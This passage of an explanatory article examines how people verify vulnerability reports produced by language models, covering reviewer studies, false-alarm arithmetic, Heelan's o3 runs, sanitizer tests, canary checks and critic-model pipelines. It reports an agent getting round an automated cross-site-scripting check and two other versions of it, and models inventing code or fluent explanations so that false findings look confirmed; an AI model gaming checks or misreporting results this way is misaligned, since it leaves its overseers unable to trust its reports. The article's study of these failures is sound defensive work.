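One expert commented that the model had reported a use-after-free that wasn't there. Another admitted to relying on the model too much and working less carefully, and "sometimes" missing "important details" as a result.

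### Reviewers who start from a model's review

An experiment on code review better measures what people miss. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small Java or Python programs in which the researchers had planted problems. The developers had an average of 11 years of programming experience, and all but one were working as professional developers.

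The reviews were split into three groups of 24. In the first, reviewers started from nothing, and in the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT running GPT-4. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatically generated.

| Starting point | Issues reported, mean | Planted issues found, median | Different lines commented on | Time, median | Confidence out of 5, mean |
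|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% | 484 | 37 min | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT's review | 11.8 | 50% | 371 | 42 min | 3.7 |
| Review listing every planted issue | 9.6 | usually 100% | 407 | 50 min | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If reviewers had searched for the rest as successfully as people working alone, they would have reported about 70% of the issues, but they reported only half. This calculation assumes that the issues ChatGPT found were no easier to find than the others, which is unlikely, so the true shortfall is probably smaller. Still, reviewers added very few planted issues to the ones ChatGPT had found. One problem ChatGPT missed was a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

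The reviewers also focused on the places ChatGPT had flagged, and as a group they commented on fewer different lines. Tufano and colleagues interpret this as bias from seeing the review first. The differences in time and confidence weren't significant, so reviewers who had looked less widely felt about as sure of their work.

Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised, but this may not be overreliance. The paper doesn't report how many of those issues were false, and many of the rest were valid but trivial, such as a suggestion to add comments to code that was already clear, so keeping them wasn't an error.

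The experiment has other limits as evidence about security work. About three quarters of the planted issues concerned maintainability, and none of the examples in the paper is a memory error. The programs had at most 528 lines. The researchers also warn that the study may have been too small to detect some effects. GPT-4 is far behind current models, which would probably have found more of the planted issues.

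Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 85 participants in which existing review comments helped people find specific types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. They also cite one in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. Anything that directs a reviewer's attention can therefore affect what they find, whether or not it comes from a model.

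In practice, people may prefer the arrangement that narrows their search. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two review tools with developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. One presented a model's review at the start, and the other answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred the upfront review, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after a manual one.

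### How well experts judge the benefit

After the reverse-engineering study, participants rated each of the model's features. According to Basque and colleagues, the participants' opinions strongly matched the measured results for only two features. Participants rightly considered summaries useful and the vulnerability search harmful. Experts also praised features such as suggested variable names and descriptions of library functions, although their performance hardly changed with a model. But the study didn't test each feature separately, and a feature can make work more pleasant without improving the score.

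A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a clearer mismatch among software developers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each one. The developers believed the tools made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's (2026) restatement of the result.

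These developers knew their projects well and were doing real work, yet they were wrong even about whether the tools saved time. The trial is evidence against relying on an expert's impression that a model is helping. It didn't measure whether the developers accepted false explanations, so it doesn't show how often models mislead experts.

The slowdown result is out of date. The trial used tools from February to June 2025, and that August METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

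METR considers these results unreliable because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. It believes AI sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

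A reanalysis of the second trial suggests that developers can partly tell where AI will help. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. This is one blogger's analysis, and it relies on data with the same gaps.

EURECOM compares the first METR trial with the reverse-engineering study and argues that both show that checking and correcting a model's output takes effort, which can cancel out what experts gain. The experts' results in the reverse-engineering study fit that explanation, but the study didn't record how much time they spent checking answers.

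### Security decisions and confident wording

Other experiments have tested security decisions that don't involve reading code. Their participants were not experts, but the results show how people respond to a model's tone and mistakes.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to identify phishing emails and 24 people with a computer science background to spot intrusions in network traffic records. No one in the second group was a professional analyst. Participants judged some examples alone and others with a model they could question.

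GPT-4, the model used for the intrusion task, missed half of the intrusions on its own. Participants caught 59% alone and 75% with GPT-4, so they didn't simply accept the model's false assurances. Part of the gain may come from practice, however, because everyone did the task alone first.

On balance, the models helped. Across both tasks, participants corrected a mistake after seeing the model's advice in 28 cases, and in eight they made an error of commission by giving up a correct answer for a wrong one. In another 14 cases, they ignored correct advice and kept a wrong answer.

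In the phishing task, the odds that a participant followed the model were nearly five times higher when it stated its answer firmly. Tariq and colleagues conclude that people accept confident advice more readily even when it is wrong. Obvious phishing emails may instead have produced both firmer answers and more agreement. The researchers had instructed the models not to side too early with a participant's guess, because overly agreeable models had biased people in pilot tests.

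Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 master's students without a model with 10 who could use one. All had some background in cybersecurity. The group with a model did better on the easy tasks. For example, 88% recognised that one email was not phishing, compared with 18% of the other group.

On a harder task, the students had to match defences to threats. According to the paper, students with a model often paired redundancy (keeping spare systems) with threats it offers little protection against. *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025), a Help Net Security article, reports that people's answers on this task became less reliable with a model.

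The paper's chart contradicts the claim about redundancy. It shows that every student with a model paired redundancy with ransomware, which Pekaric and colleagues call a good match, whereas students without a model spread their answers over all four threats.

The chart shows that the answers became much more uniform with a model. This could matter for a security team even if the answers are usually right, because colleagues who asked the same model may make the same mistake and, without a disagreement, have less reason to look at the code again.

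### Professionals at work

No controlled experiment seems to have measured how many false explanations professional vulnerability researchers accept when given a mixture of true and false ones. Such a study would need scarce, expensive participants and code they had never seen.

Observing professionals at work is easier. CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, analysed a ten-month trial at the security company eSentire, where 45 analysts in Ireland and Canada asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, or about seven per analyst each month. They used it mostly for routine, low-risk tasks, perhaps because they were cautious about trusting it with harder ones. But these tasks included analysing malware code, where a wrong explanation is as hard to spot as it was for the reverse engineers who reported the invented overflow.

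## Checking a finding by running the code

Most vulnerability researchers can run the program they are studying, unlike the reverse engineers who reported an overflow that didn't exist. Testing every claim takes time, so it helps to know beforehand how many of the vulnerabilities a model reports are likely to be false.

### Rare flaws and false alarms

Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable. A reviewer, human or machine, catches 90% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The reviewer then raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 1.8% of the alarms are correct.

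Catching more of the vulnerable functions hardly improves the share of alarms that are right. If a reviewer caught all 100 but still flagged 5% of the safe functions, about 2.0% of the alarms would be right. If the reviewer instead kept the original detection rate and flagged only 0.1% of the safe functions, there would be about 100 false alarms, and 47% of all alarms would be right.

In the 2025 talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt makes the same point using a medical test. If 1 person in 10,000 has a disease and the test is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

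Researchers don't pick functions at random. If 1 function in 50 is vulnerable in a neglected parser that handles network input, the reviewer that wrongly flags 5% of safe functions will be correct in about 27% of its flags. The choice of code to review can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

Running the code works as a second filter. Suppose researchers trigger 80% of the real flaws among the 5,085 alarms and, through mistakes in their tests, also seem to trigger 0.5% of the false alarms. They are left with 72 real flaws and about 25 false alarms, so 74% of the remaining alarms are real. They also lose the 18 real flaws they couldn't trigger.

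### A hundred runs of o3

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), Sean Heelan reports how often OpenAI's o3 was right about real kernel code. He had been auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. He tested o3 on a use-after-free he had already found by hand in the code that logs users in with Kerberos.

Heelan gave o3 the code that handles a login request, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that receives requests, about 3,300 lines in all. He told it to look for use-after-free flaws and to prefer reporting nothing over reporting a false alarm. He then ran the same prompt 100 times.

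o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, concluded in 66 that there was no bug, and produced 28 false alarms. These add up to 102, perhaps because some runs contained more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did.

All 66 clean verdicts were wrong, and they concerned code that a remote attacker can reach. At a detection rate of 8%, a researcher would need about 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and would also get about ten false alarms. Heelan's request to avoid false alarms may also have reduced the number of detections, as similar wording did in experiments by Shahriar and colleagues. He admits that he hadn't tested whether the request helped.

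o3 would achieve a worse ratio than eight true reports to 28 false ones on unknown code. Heelan knew that this code contained a flaw, and in a handler without one, every report would be false.

He then gave o3 the code for all the request handlers at once, about 12,000 lines. It found the known flaw in only one run of 100, but the other reports included a real use-after-free that he hadn't known about, in the code that logs users off. Heelan puts the signal-to-noise ratio here at about 1 to 50. Checking 51 reports would take about 21 hours at the 25 minutes per warning that one research team needed, or two and a half hours at Kosman's three minutes.

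### What other people have counted

o3 is an old model by now, and newer systems have produced both much better and equally poor ratios. The table collects counts from Heelan, from curl's maintainers, from the firms that assessed Claude Mythos Preview, and from OpenAnt, a system that Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, ran on eight open-source projects.

| Findings | Who or what judged them | Share that held up |
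|---|---|---|
| o3 on one ksmbd handler, 2025 | Heelan, who knew the flaw | 8 of 36 |
| o3 on all ksmbd handlers, 2025 | Heelan | about 1 in 50 |
| Reports to curl, 2025 | curl's maintainers | about 5% |
| Reports to curl, by April 2026 | curl's maintainers | 15–16% |
| Mythos scan of curl, May 2026 | curl's maintainers | 1 of 5 |
| Trail of Bits engineer on curl, June 2026 | curl's maintainers | 1 of 22 |
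| Claude Mythos Preview on many projects | Independent firms | 90.6% of 1,752 |
| OpenAnt on eight projects, 2026 | Tests written by a model | 144 of 190 |

These figures don't measure the same thing. The curl team counts only confirmed vulnerabilities, so an ordinary bug lowers the ratio even if the model described it correctly. According to daniel.haxx.se, AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, and probably a dozen or more of those were for vulnerabilities. Only about one fix in 20 therefore addressed a vulnerability, but the others were still useful.

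How often a tool's findings are correct also depends on the code it searches. A tool that works equally well everywhere will be right less often where fewer flaws remain. People have searched curl for flaws for decades, and the Mythos report noted that it is among the most heavily tested C programs. So the 90.6% for Mythos Preview and the one in five from curl don't contradict each other, especially since five findings are too few to estimate a rate.

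Some published reports count the findings that passed validation but not those that failed. SRLabs relays Anthropic's report that it had validated more than 500 severe flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6. This shows that the model can find flaws, but not how often it is right. In February 2026, Joe Malcolm pointed out on a security mailing list that Anthropic's three published examples seemed to have no CVE numbers, and that two of the fixes had not yet appeared in a release. He asked whether the maintainers agreed that the flaws were significant.

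A researcher would have to measure the ratio for her own model, prompt and target by testing a batch of findings, because she can't look it up.

### From claim to sanitizer report

One example is the claim about `set_name`, that a remote attacker can become an administrator by sending the server an over-long user name. The name goes into a 64-byte array, and the four-byte field `is_admin` comes right after the array.

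The researcher first builds two versions of the server, the one the claim is about and the latest one, since the developers may already have fixed the flaw. She keeps the default build options and adds a sanitizer. If the flaw appears only after she changes an option, that option is part of the claim.

Before running anything, the researcher writes down what the claim predicts, including the function where the error occurs, whether it is a read or a write, and how many bytes it involves. She then sends an input that should trigger the flaw and a similar one that shouldn't. If both cause an error, the error doesn't depend on the difference between them.

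AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer for memory errors, places forbidden zones around each block of memory and treats freed blocks as forbidden as well. It stops the program at the first access to a forbidden byte, and prints the kind of access, its size, the chain of calls that led to it and where the program allocated or freed the block. Suppose the server allocates each session (68 bytes) and each packet separately, and `get_length` doesn't cap the length. Four packets then give these results:

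| Length field | Bytes of name in the packet | Sanitizer report |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | None |
| 68 | 68 | None, although the copy has overwritten `is_admin` |
| 69 | 69 | Write past the end of the session, in `set_name` |
| 69 | 0 | Read past the end of the packet, in `set_name` |

The 68-byte packet does what the claim describes, but the sanitizer reports nothing. `name` and `is_admin` are in the same memory block, so the copy never touches memory that the sanitizer marks as off-limits. Someone who tested only that length might reject a true claim.

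The packet without a name produces a report about a different flaw, because the server reads past the end of the packet before it writes anything, and the sanitizer stops the program at that read. A researcher who looks only for the word "overflow" will believe she has confirmed the write. If the server received all packets into one large buffer, the same read would stay inside that buffer and the sanitizer would not report it.

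Even the 69-byte packet doesn't confirm the whole claim, because it shows memory corruption but not administrator access. To test for administrator access, she has to send 68 bytes with nonzero values at the end and check whether the server accepts a command reserved for administrators.

Finally, she confirms that her input crosses the same boundary as an attacker's would. She sends the packet over the network to a running server in its normal configuration, as a client without an account. A small test program that calls `set_name` directly is quicker to write, but it skips the loop that receives packets, which may drop any packet with a large length field.

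### Planted evidence

Even when an agent can run the code, someone still has to decide what the run showed. Dolan-Gavitt, who works at XBOW, a company that builds agents to hunt for vulnerabilities, warns that letting a model run commands doesn't stop false alarms. In an example from his slides, a quoting mistake led an agent to read the password file on its own machine instead of the target's.

His remedy is to check findings with ordinary code. Before the agent starts, the testers plant a canary, a long random string, somewhere an attacker should not be able to read, such as a file outside the folder that the web server publishes, a database table, another user's private profile or a page for administrators. The agent then attacks the application. If it returns the string, a simple comparison with the original confirms that it got past a protection.

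A fluent explanation can't help a model pass this check, because it doesn't change the comparison. A random identifier of the usual kind has more than 10³⁶ possible values, so the chance of guessing it is practically zero. The share of wrong flags therefore falls almost to zero, and when flaws are rare, that share determines whether alarms are worth reading.

When testers can't plant anything, as on a company's live website, the agent must supply evidence that code can replay. For a suspected SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database query, Dolan-Gavitt asks the agent for one request that makes the database wait one second and another that makes it wait five. The checking code sends both and measures the difference. XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* describes such a check on Z-Push, an open-source server that synchronises mail with phones. The system reported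 the flaw only after confirming that the delays were consistent and differed from the response to harmless inputs.

These replay checks are easier to cheat. One tested for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in a page of the target site. It opened the agent's link in an automated browser and waited for a pop-up. Dolan-Gavitt had forgotten to check the type of link, and the agent submitted one that contained the script, so the pop-up was not evidence of a flaw in the target site. The agent also got around two other versions of the check.

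The method still produces false positives, despite the claim of zero in the talk's title. Some web applications for home storage devices are designed to let users read any file, so an agent that obtains the canary there hasn't found a flaw. In early tests, agents also obtained canaries by logging in with the default administrator password. A checker that requires a script able to fetch any file lets through fewer false alarms than one that accepts a single request returning the server's password file, but it misses more real flaws.

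Still, Dolan-Gavitt's team reported 174 vulnerabilities in applications it had collected from a public library of software images. At the time of the talk, 22 had CVE numbers, most of the others were pending, and about 650 more findings were waiting to be reported.

Canaries suit flaws that expose data. An overflow in a C program may corrupt memory without revealing a secret, so the sanitizer replaces the planted string. Here too, the researcher or her own script should run the program and collect the sanitizer's output, because a model can write a convincing report of a crash that never happened, as in the invented HTTP/3 flaw in curl.

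### When a model writes the test and grades it

OpenAnt shows how this precaution can lapse. It first narrows a project down to functions that outside input can reach, and a model flags suspicious ones. A model then plays a remote attacker with only a browser and no administrator rights, and tries several attacks. Across the eight projects, 190 of 376 flagged findings remained after this step. For each, another model wrote a test script and described the environment it needed, and the system ran the test in an isolated container. The test itself reported the outcome in one of five categories.

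The tests confirmed 144 findings. Another 24 were inconclusive, 13 did not reproduce, 8 ended in errors and 1 was blocked. Korda and Evron call the 75.8% confirmation rate "independent validation" of the earlier stage, but it is not very independent, because a model wrote the attack, the environment and the rule for success. A mistake about the code can affect all three, as when GPT-5.4 invented surrounding code that made false curl reports appear true. The paper does not report how many findings a human or a maintainer confirmed.

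The result is more useful than a list of untested findings, since a reviewer can at least read and repeat a test that runs. It would be stronger if a fixed script checked the outcome and if each test also ran against a version of the program with the suspected flaw removed.

XBOW argues that a smarter model wouldn't solve the problem, because a model has no direct access to what a program did. Dolan-Gavitt is more cautious and thinks models may learn to check their own findings, citing models that verified their own solutions to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. XBOW sells a product that does the checking outside the model, which is a reason to give its certainty less weight.

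### What a run leaves open

A sanitizer report can expose a false explanation of a real flaw, but only if somebody compares the report with the explanation. In the cache example, a test that evicts an entry with a single reference would trigger the use-after-free, and anyone who checks only for a crash would conclude that the model was right. But the report would show both the release and the later read in `evict_entry`, and `cache_remove`, which the model blamed, would appear in neither call stack.

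A clean run is weak evidence that code is safe, and weaker still when a flaw depends on timing. If a flaw appears only when two threads collide, and they collide in one attempt out of 500, then 100 attempts will all look clean about 82% of the time. Korda and Evron acknowledge that some of the findings their tests couldn't reproduce may be real.

In the Kerberos flaw, the kernel freed a user record while the session still pointed to it. Heelan, an expert, first proposed setting the pointer to null immediately after the kernel freed the record. A test that triggered the flaw from one connection would probably have passed with this fix. But SMB lets two connections share a session, so a thread serving the other connection can read the pointer after the kernel frees the record and before it clears the pointer.

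Heelan realised this only when he read o3's report on the logoff code, which already set the pointer to null but was still vulnerable. He went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw and found that some made the same mistake he had and others didn't. So in theory he would have written a better fix with o3's help, but he adds that with so many false alarms he might not have read each report carefully enough to notice. The official description of the flaw, which the security company Mondoo reproduces, gives the same reason why clearing the pointer was not enough.

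### Tests that create their own flaw

A run can also produce a genuine crash that no attacker could cause. This test calls the label-copying function from the device program directly.

```c
struct device d;
char label[40];
memset(label, 'A', sizeof(label));
copy_label(&d, label, sizeof(label));   /* d has 36 bytes */
```

AddressSanitizer will correctly report a 40-byte write past the end of `d`. But if `handle_request` is the only way in, the claim of a vulnerability is false, because that function rejects every label longer than 32 bytes and the test created a state that the program never reaches. If the same label were passed to `handle_request`, the function would return −1 and AddressSanitizer would report no error.

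This mistake is easy to spot in four lines of code, but much harder in a test application with its own server, settings and dependencies. The best-known case is React2Shell, a critical vulnerability from December 2025. React is a library for building web pages, and newer versions let a browser call selected functions on the server. The flaw let attackers run code on servers that used this feature. Lachlan Davidson (2025) writes in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that he reported it to Meta on 29 November and that the fix followed on 3 December.

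Within about a day, people were sharing supposed proofs of concept that Davidson considered invalid. They worked only if the developer had deliberately let browsers call dangerous server functions, such as one that runs commands or writes files. A tester could build such an application, send it a request and watch a command run on the server, but this would only demonstrate a weakness the tester had built in. Davidson writes that exposing those functions would be dangerous "no matter what", and that Next.js, a popular framework built on React, doesn't include them in the list of server functions it manages.

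A control run on the patched code should reveal whether the test application is dangerous even without the flaw. If the request still works after the patch, it doesn't depend on the flaw the developers fixed. Anyone testing a claim against a known fix can make this comparison.

The invalid proofs also gave false assurance, which probably did more harm than the false confirmations. An administrator who tried one against an ordinary unpatched Next.js site would have seen it fail and might have concluded that the site was safe. Davidson warned about this mistake. The security company Miggo explains that the underlying theory was wrong because the flaw is triggered before the server looks up which function to call. A server that offers browsers no functions is therefore still exposed if it processes this type of request. A team that believed the theory would have searched its code for dangerous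 functions, found none and postponed the update.

It is uncertain how much of this came from language models. Jacob Baines (2025) writes in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* that the first wave was almost entirely useless AI output, until a working proof of concept appeared on the afternoon of 4 December. His company, VulnCheck, reviews public exploits by hand. By noon on 10 December it had accepted 128 from GitHub and rejected 127. The rejected ones included broken and misleading code of all kinds, and Baines doesn't count how many a model wrote.

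Scanners misled people in the other direction. Davidson notes that some hosting providers had added runtime protection, so a site with a vulnerable version might not be exploitable, and many of the resulting bug bounty reports may have been false alarms. He couldn't yet publish a reliable test, so he advised patching when in doubt. For a website owner, updating is often easier than finding out whether an attack would have worked.

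### What curl and the Linux kernel ask for

Projects that receive vulnerability reports now try to get these checks done before a report arrives. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page calls four items absolutely necessary:

- the range of affected versions, checked against a recent one;
- a description of the problem, with traces that show it happening;
- a reproducer, meaning a way to trigger the problem and confirm that it occurred;
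- any conditions on configuration, permissions or timing.

It also says that, to count, the bug should give an attacker an ability he isn't supposed to have on a correctly configured production system. Most reports to the kernel's security team turn out to be ordinary bugs.

Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* describes additional rules that the developer Willy Tarreau wrote for reports made with AI help. Reporters must have the tool produce a reproducer and must test it thoroughly. If the reproducer fails, or the tool can't produce one, they should seriously doubt the report. They should also ask the tool for a fix and test it, leave out speculative consequences, and have the tool read the kernel's description of its threat model.

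Reporters must also treat bugs found with AI as public knowledge, because several researchers tend to find the same ones, often on the same day. They should mention that a reproducer exists but share it only if a maintainer asks for it.

The kernel page states that an issue nobody can reproduce is by definition not exploitable, and so not a security bug. This is a sensible rule for sorting reports, since maintainers can't act on every suspicion, but it is false as a claim about code. A flaw that depends on timing may appear in one person's test and not in another's. A researcher who fails to reproduce a claimed flaw has grounds for not reporting it, but not for telling anyone that the code is safe.

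curl puts more weight on what doesn't count. curl's disclosure policy rules out flaws in test code, in debug builds, and in experimental features that are off by default. It also usually rules out flaws that appear only when an application uses the library in ways the documentation doesn't allow. Even a crash that a malicious server can cause will probably not qualify if nothing worse follows. A sanitizer report can be perfectly accurate in all of these cases, so a reporter has to read the policy as well as the trace. The project asks for flaws that reproduce on the latest release and on the current development code.

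daniel.haxx.se's *Do excellent vulnerability reports* adds advice on the report itself. Stenberg wants a stand-alone script or program that his team can build and run, a patch even if it is imperfect, and the earliest affected version. Without a reproducer, the maintainers have to write one, because they need it as a test for the fix. Models have made this part much easier. Stenberg writes in another post that many AI-assisted reports now come with good reproducers, and that what used to be complicated work takes "a prompt or two".

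Stenberg also asks that the report open with a short paragraph, written by a human, on what the problem is and what harm it leads to, since a reproducer can't explain this. He calls the paragraph a reality check, and a reporter who can't write it doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it.

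## Checking the explanation claim by claim

When researchers can't run the code, or when running it wouldn't settle a claim, they have to check the explanation by splitting it into separate claims and comparing each with the source code.

### A line for every claim

Suppose a model explains that `copy_label` in the device program is safe because the program validates labels before copying them. The researcher can ask for the explanation again as a list of claims, each with a line of source code beside it.

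| Claim | Supporting line |
|---|---|
| `handle_request` rejects lengths above 32 | `if (c->label_len > sizeof(d->label))` |
| It does so before the copy | `return -1;`, above the call to `apply_config` |
| `apply_config` passes on the same length | `copy_label(d, c->label, c->label_len);` |
| Nothing else calls `copy_label` | None |
| Only `handle_request` calls `apply_config` | None |

The claims that come with a line number take a minute to confirm. The other two are about the absence of code, so no line can support them. The last one is false because `restore_backup` also calls `apply_config`. Asking for a line number for each claim exposes invented functions as soon as somebody opens the file, and it shows which claims need a search. It doesn't catch a line that exists but does less than the explanation needs, like the comparison in `limit_count`, which an attacker can disable.

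A program can do the most mechanical part of this checking. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, describes a bug-hunting procedure in which a fresh agent compares every finding with the source code and a program also checks the findings. The program first checked only the file format, but a later version also checks the line numbers and function names.

When an agent claims to have tested something, the evidence is in its log. Thacker (2026), in *we built a hackbot*, describes a system he and a partner built to search websites for flaws that companies pay people to report. Its first reports looked impressive but were mostly worthless. Thacker and his partner began recording every command, request and conclusion, and found this record more valuable than the findings.

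### The called function and the manual, in the present version

The next habit is to read what a called function is documented to do in the version the program uses. On OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, a program can give up abilities it won't need by passing a list of keywords to the system call `pledge`. The kernel usually kills the program if it later tries anything the list doesn't allow.

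```c
pledge("stdio rpath tmppath", NULL);
```

A model might explain that an attacker who takes over a program with this line can read files and create temporary ones, but can't open a network connection. That was true of older OpenBSD releases, but according to *PLEDGE(2)*, the manual page dated June 30, 2026, the keyword for temporary files no longer exists, and a call that uses it fails with an error. This program ignores the result of the call, so it would presumably keep running with no restrictions. The explanation is now falsely reassuring, even though the program hasn't changed.

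Even the right manual can leave a question open. On the same page, OpenBSD lists `kill`, which sends signals to processes, under the keyword `proc` and not under `stdio`, but adds that `kill` "may still operate on the process group with pid 0". This could mean that a program without `proc` can still signal the other processes in its own group. A researcher who needs to be sure would have to read the kernel source or write a short test.

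Reading one function and its manual page takes a few minutes, but the time needed grows quickly with call depth. OpenAnt, Korda and Evron's system, gives its model the called functions down to three levels. If each function calls five others, that makes 155 functions, too many for a person to read for one claim. It makes sense to read the direct callees and go deeper only where the value or pointer in question does, as with `devm_kasprintf` and its helper.

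### A second model with orders to refute

A model's argument for a finding will often omit evidence against it. Some teams therefore give each finding, without the argument, to another model and instruct it to show that the finding is wrong.

When Thacker and his partner first counted honestly, roughly 80% of their system's findings were false. One agent had been sending another messages such as "there is definitely a bug here. find it!", which probably made the problem worse. After they added a validator whose only job was to disprove findings, the share of false ones fell to about 60%.

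Before the change there were four false findings for every real one, and afterwards there were one and a half, so a real finding was about 2.7 times as likely to survive as a false one. Survival is therefore useful but fairly weak evidence that a finding is real. The ratio also doesn't show how many real flaws the validator threw away. Out of 100 findings, the validator may have kept all 20 real ones and removed 50 false ones, or it may have lost 10 real ones and removed 65 false ones. In both cases, 60% of the remaining findings are false.

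The two researchers now list 126 vulnerabilities that they found with the system and reported. They count 112 (89%) as real, including 35 that someone else had reported first and some that companies were still reviewing. Since 60% of validated findings were false, someone, most likely the researchers, must have sorted them again before sending the reports.

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a staged review of suspected flaws, used during a 31-day search of seven targets, including the encryption library OpenSSL. In the first round, one agent argued that a flaw was real and two others, given only the claim, tried to refute it. The second round had two advocates and three critics, one of whom was again given only the claim. Surviving candidates went through a test and then a review by a critic from a different model family. The process rejected about 135 of 171 candidates. Agarwal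 worked out most of these figures afterwards and did not test the process with any stage removed.

Agarwal cites a study that gives some support to starting the critics afresh. Reviewers with a fresh context did better than those who continued in the same session, and extra rounds of review made the results worse. The critic from another model family caused only about five of the rejections, but all of those candidates had survived the earlier stages. In one project it also found errors in three of 19 fixes that same-family reviewers had approved.

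Even so, ten reviewers unanimously confirmed a flaw in OpenSSL that did not exist. They believed that its code for encrypted messages contained a padding oracle, a flaw in which a program's different reactions to malformed messages help an attacker decrypt data. Another agent, starting afresh, compiled OpenSSL and refuted the claim with three tests. Reviewers also unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library. That candidate later re-entered the process and became CVE-2026-41254.

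If any one critic can veto a finding, real flaws are likely to be lost. If each of five critics wrongly refutes one real flaw in ten, and their errors are independent, they discard 41% of the real flaws (1 − 0.9⁵). Agarwal requires refutations to rest on the code, which should reduce this loss. But a critic told to refute a finding will look for a check in the code to point to, and the models in Li and Pei's experiment dismissed real bugs because they had found a check, even though it didn't work.

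People should check citations as they would code. In Heelan's experiment, about 78% of the reports were false. Agarwal gives the false-positive rate as about 28%, but 28 was the number of false reports in 100 runs, most of which produced no report.

### OpenAnt's simulated attacker

In OpenAnt, the critic model plays a remote attacker who has only a browser. Korda and Evron require it to record each step of an attack and anything that blocks the attack. It must try several approaches before giving up, because in early trials a single approach often missed flaws that another would have found. The attack must also harm someone other than the attacker, which excludes findings where users can damage only their own data.

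This stage removed about half of the flagged findings overall, but its effect varied a lot between projects.

| Project | Flagged | Left after the simulated attack | Reproduced by a generated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| WordPress | 67 | 20 | 13 |
| n8n | 118 | 62 | 49 |
| Flowise | 129 | 85 | 64 |

WordPress, n8n and Flowise are web applications, so a browser is a natural starting point for an attack. OpenSSL is a C library, which attackers often reach with a malformed certificate or a hand-built network message, so an attacker limited to a browser might fail to trigger a real flaw in it. Korda and Evron don't explain why the 25 OpenSSL findings failed, or say how many of the 186 findings that dropped out across all eight projects were real flaws.

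They write that the stage also re-examines code that the first pass had called safe or protected. The critics in the other two systems reviewed only alarms, so this is the design's most promising feature for anyone worried about false assurances, but the results don't show how many "safe" verdicts it overturned.

Such reviews cost little. The evaluation cost $1,461 in total, with nearly three quarters of it spent on finding which functions outside input could reach. Detection, simulated attacks and tests together cost about $396 for 586 functions, or less than 70 cents each. Elastic, a search-software company, pays about $2 to analyse each incoming vulnerability report with models, and that includes a separate review that challenges every conclusion. A human still makes the final decision on every report.

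### Claims as logical facts

A language model used as a critic can make the same mistake as the model it checks. Sistla and colleagues instead use a program with fixed rules to check whether an explanation's conclusion follows from its claims.

They first tried this on 20 errors in Google's internal software in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. A sanitizer had already found the errors, so the agent only had to explain them. A complete explanation must identify a variable that has no value at one place and show that its contents flow to another place and that the program uses them there. A model call turns the agent's prose into facts in Datalog, a simple logic language, and a Datalog program checks whether the facts form an unbroken chain.

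The agent explained each of the 20 errors five times, and the researchers judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. At first the checker could confirm only 18 of these, mostly because the model left out facts when converting the prose. Repeating the conversion five times and pooling the facts raised this to 36, or 41% of the valid explanations. The 36 covered 13 of the 20 errors, which is the figure in the abstract. A failed check leaves an explanation's validity unknown, so somebody still has to read the other 59%.

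In the second test, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the two pieces of code in each of 20 pairs did the same thing. It was wrong about eight pairs, and the checker caught six of those errors. In one, the agent said the string loop with its two conditions swapped was equivalent to the original, although only the original can read out of bounds. The checker also rejected three correct answers.

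In all six cases that the checker caught, the agent had wrongly called two different pieces of code equivalent. A rule that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six, which makes the result less impressive. That rule would have judged 12 pairs correctly in total, the same number as the agent, while the checker judged 15 correctly. The checker is cautious because it treats every called function as a black box, so calls to functions with different names never count as equivalent. This correctly separated `has_value` from `IsEmpty`, but it would also separate differently named functions with identical code.

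A bigger weakness is that nothing checks whether the facts match the source. Sistla and colleagues set out two conditions for a sound explanation: the code must support the claims, and the claims must support the conclusion. They test only the second and leave the first to future work. The stale comment in `evict_entry` shows why this matters. The model believed that `cache_remove`, on the sixth line of the function, frees the entry, and that the next line then uses it. With a similar rule for use-after-free, its explanation becomes:

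```
freed("e", 6).
used("e", 7).
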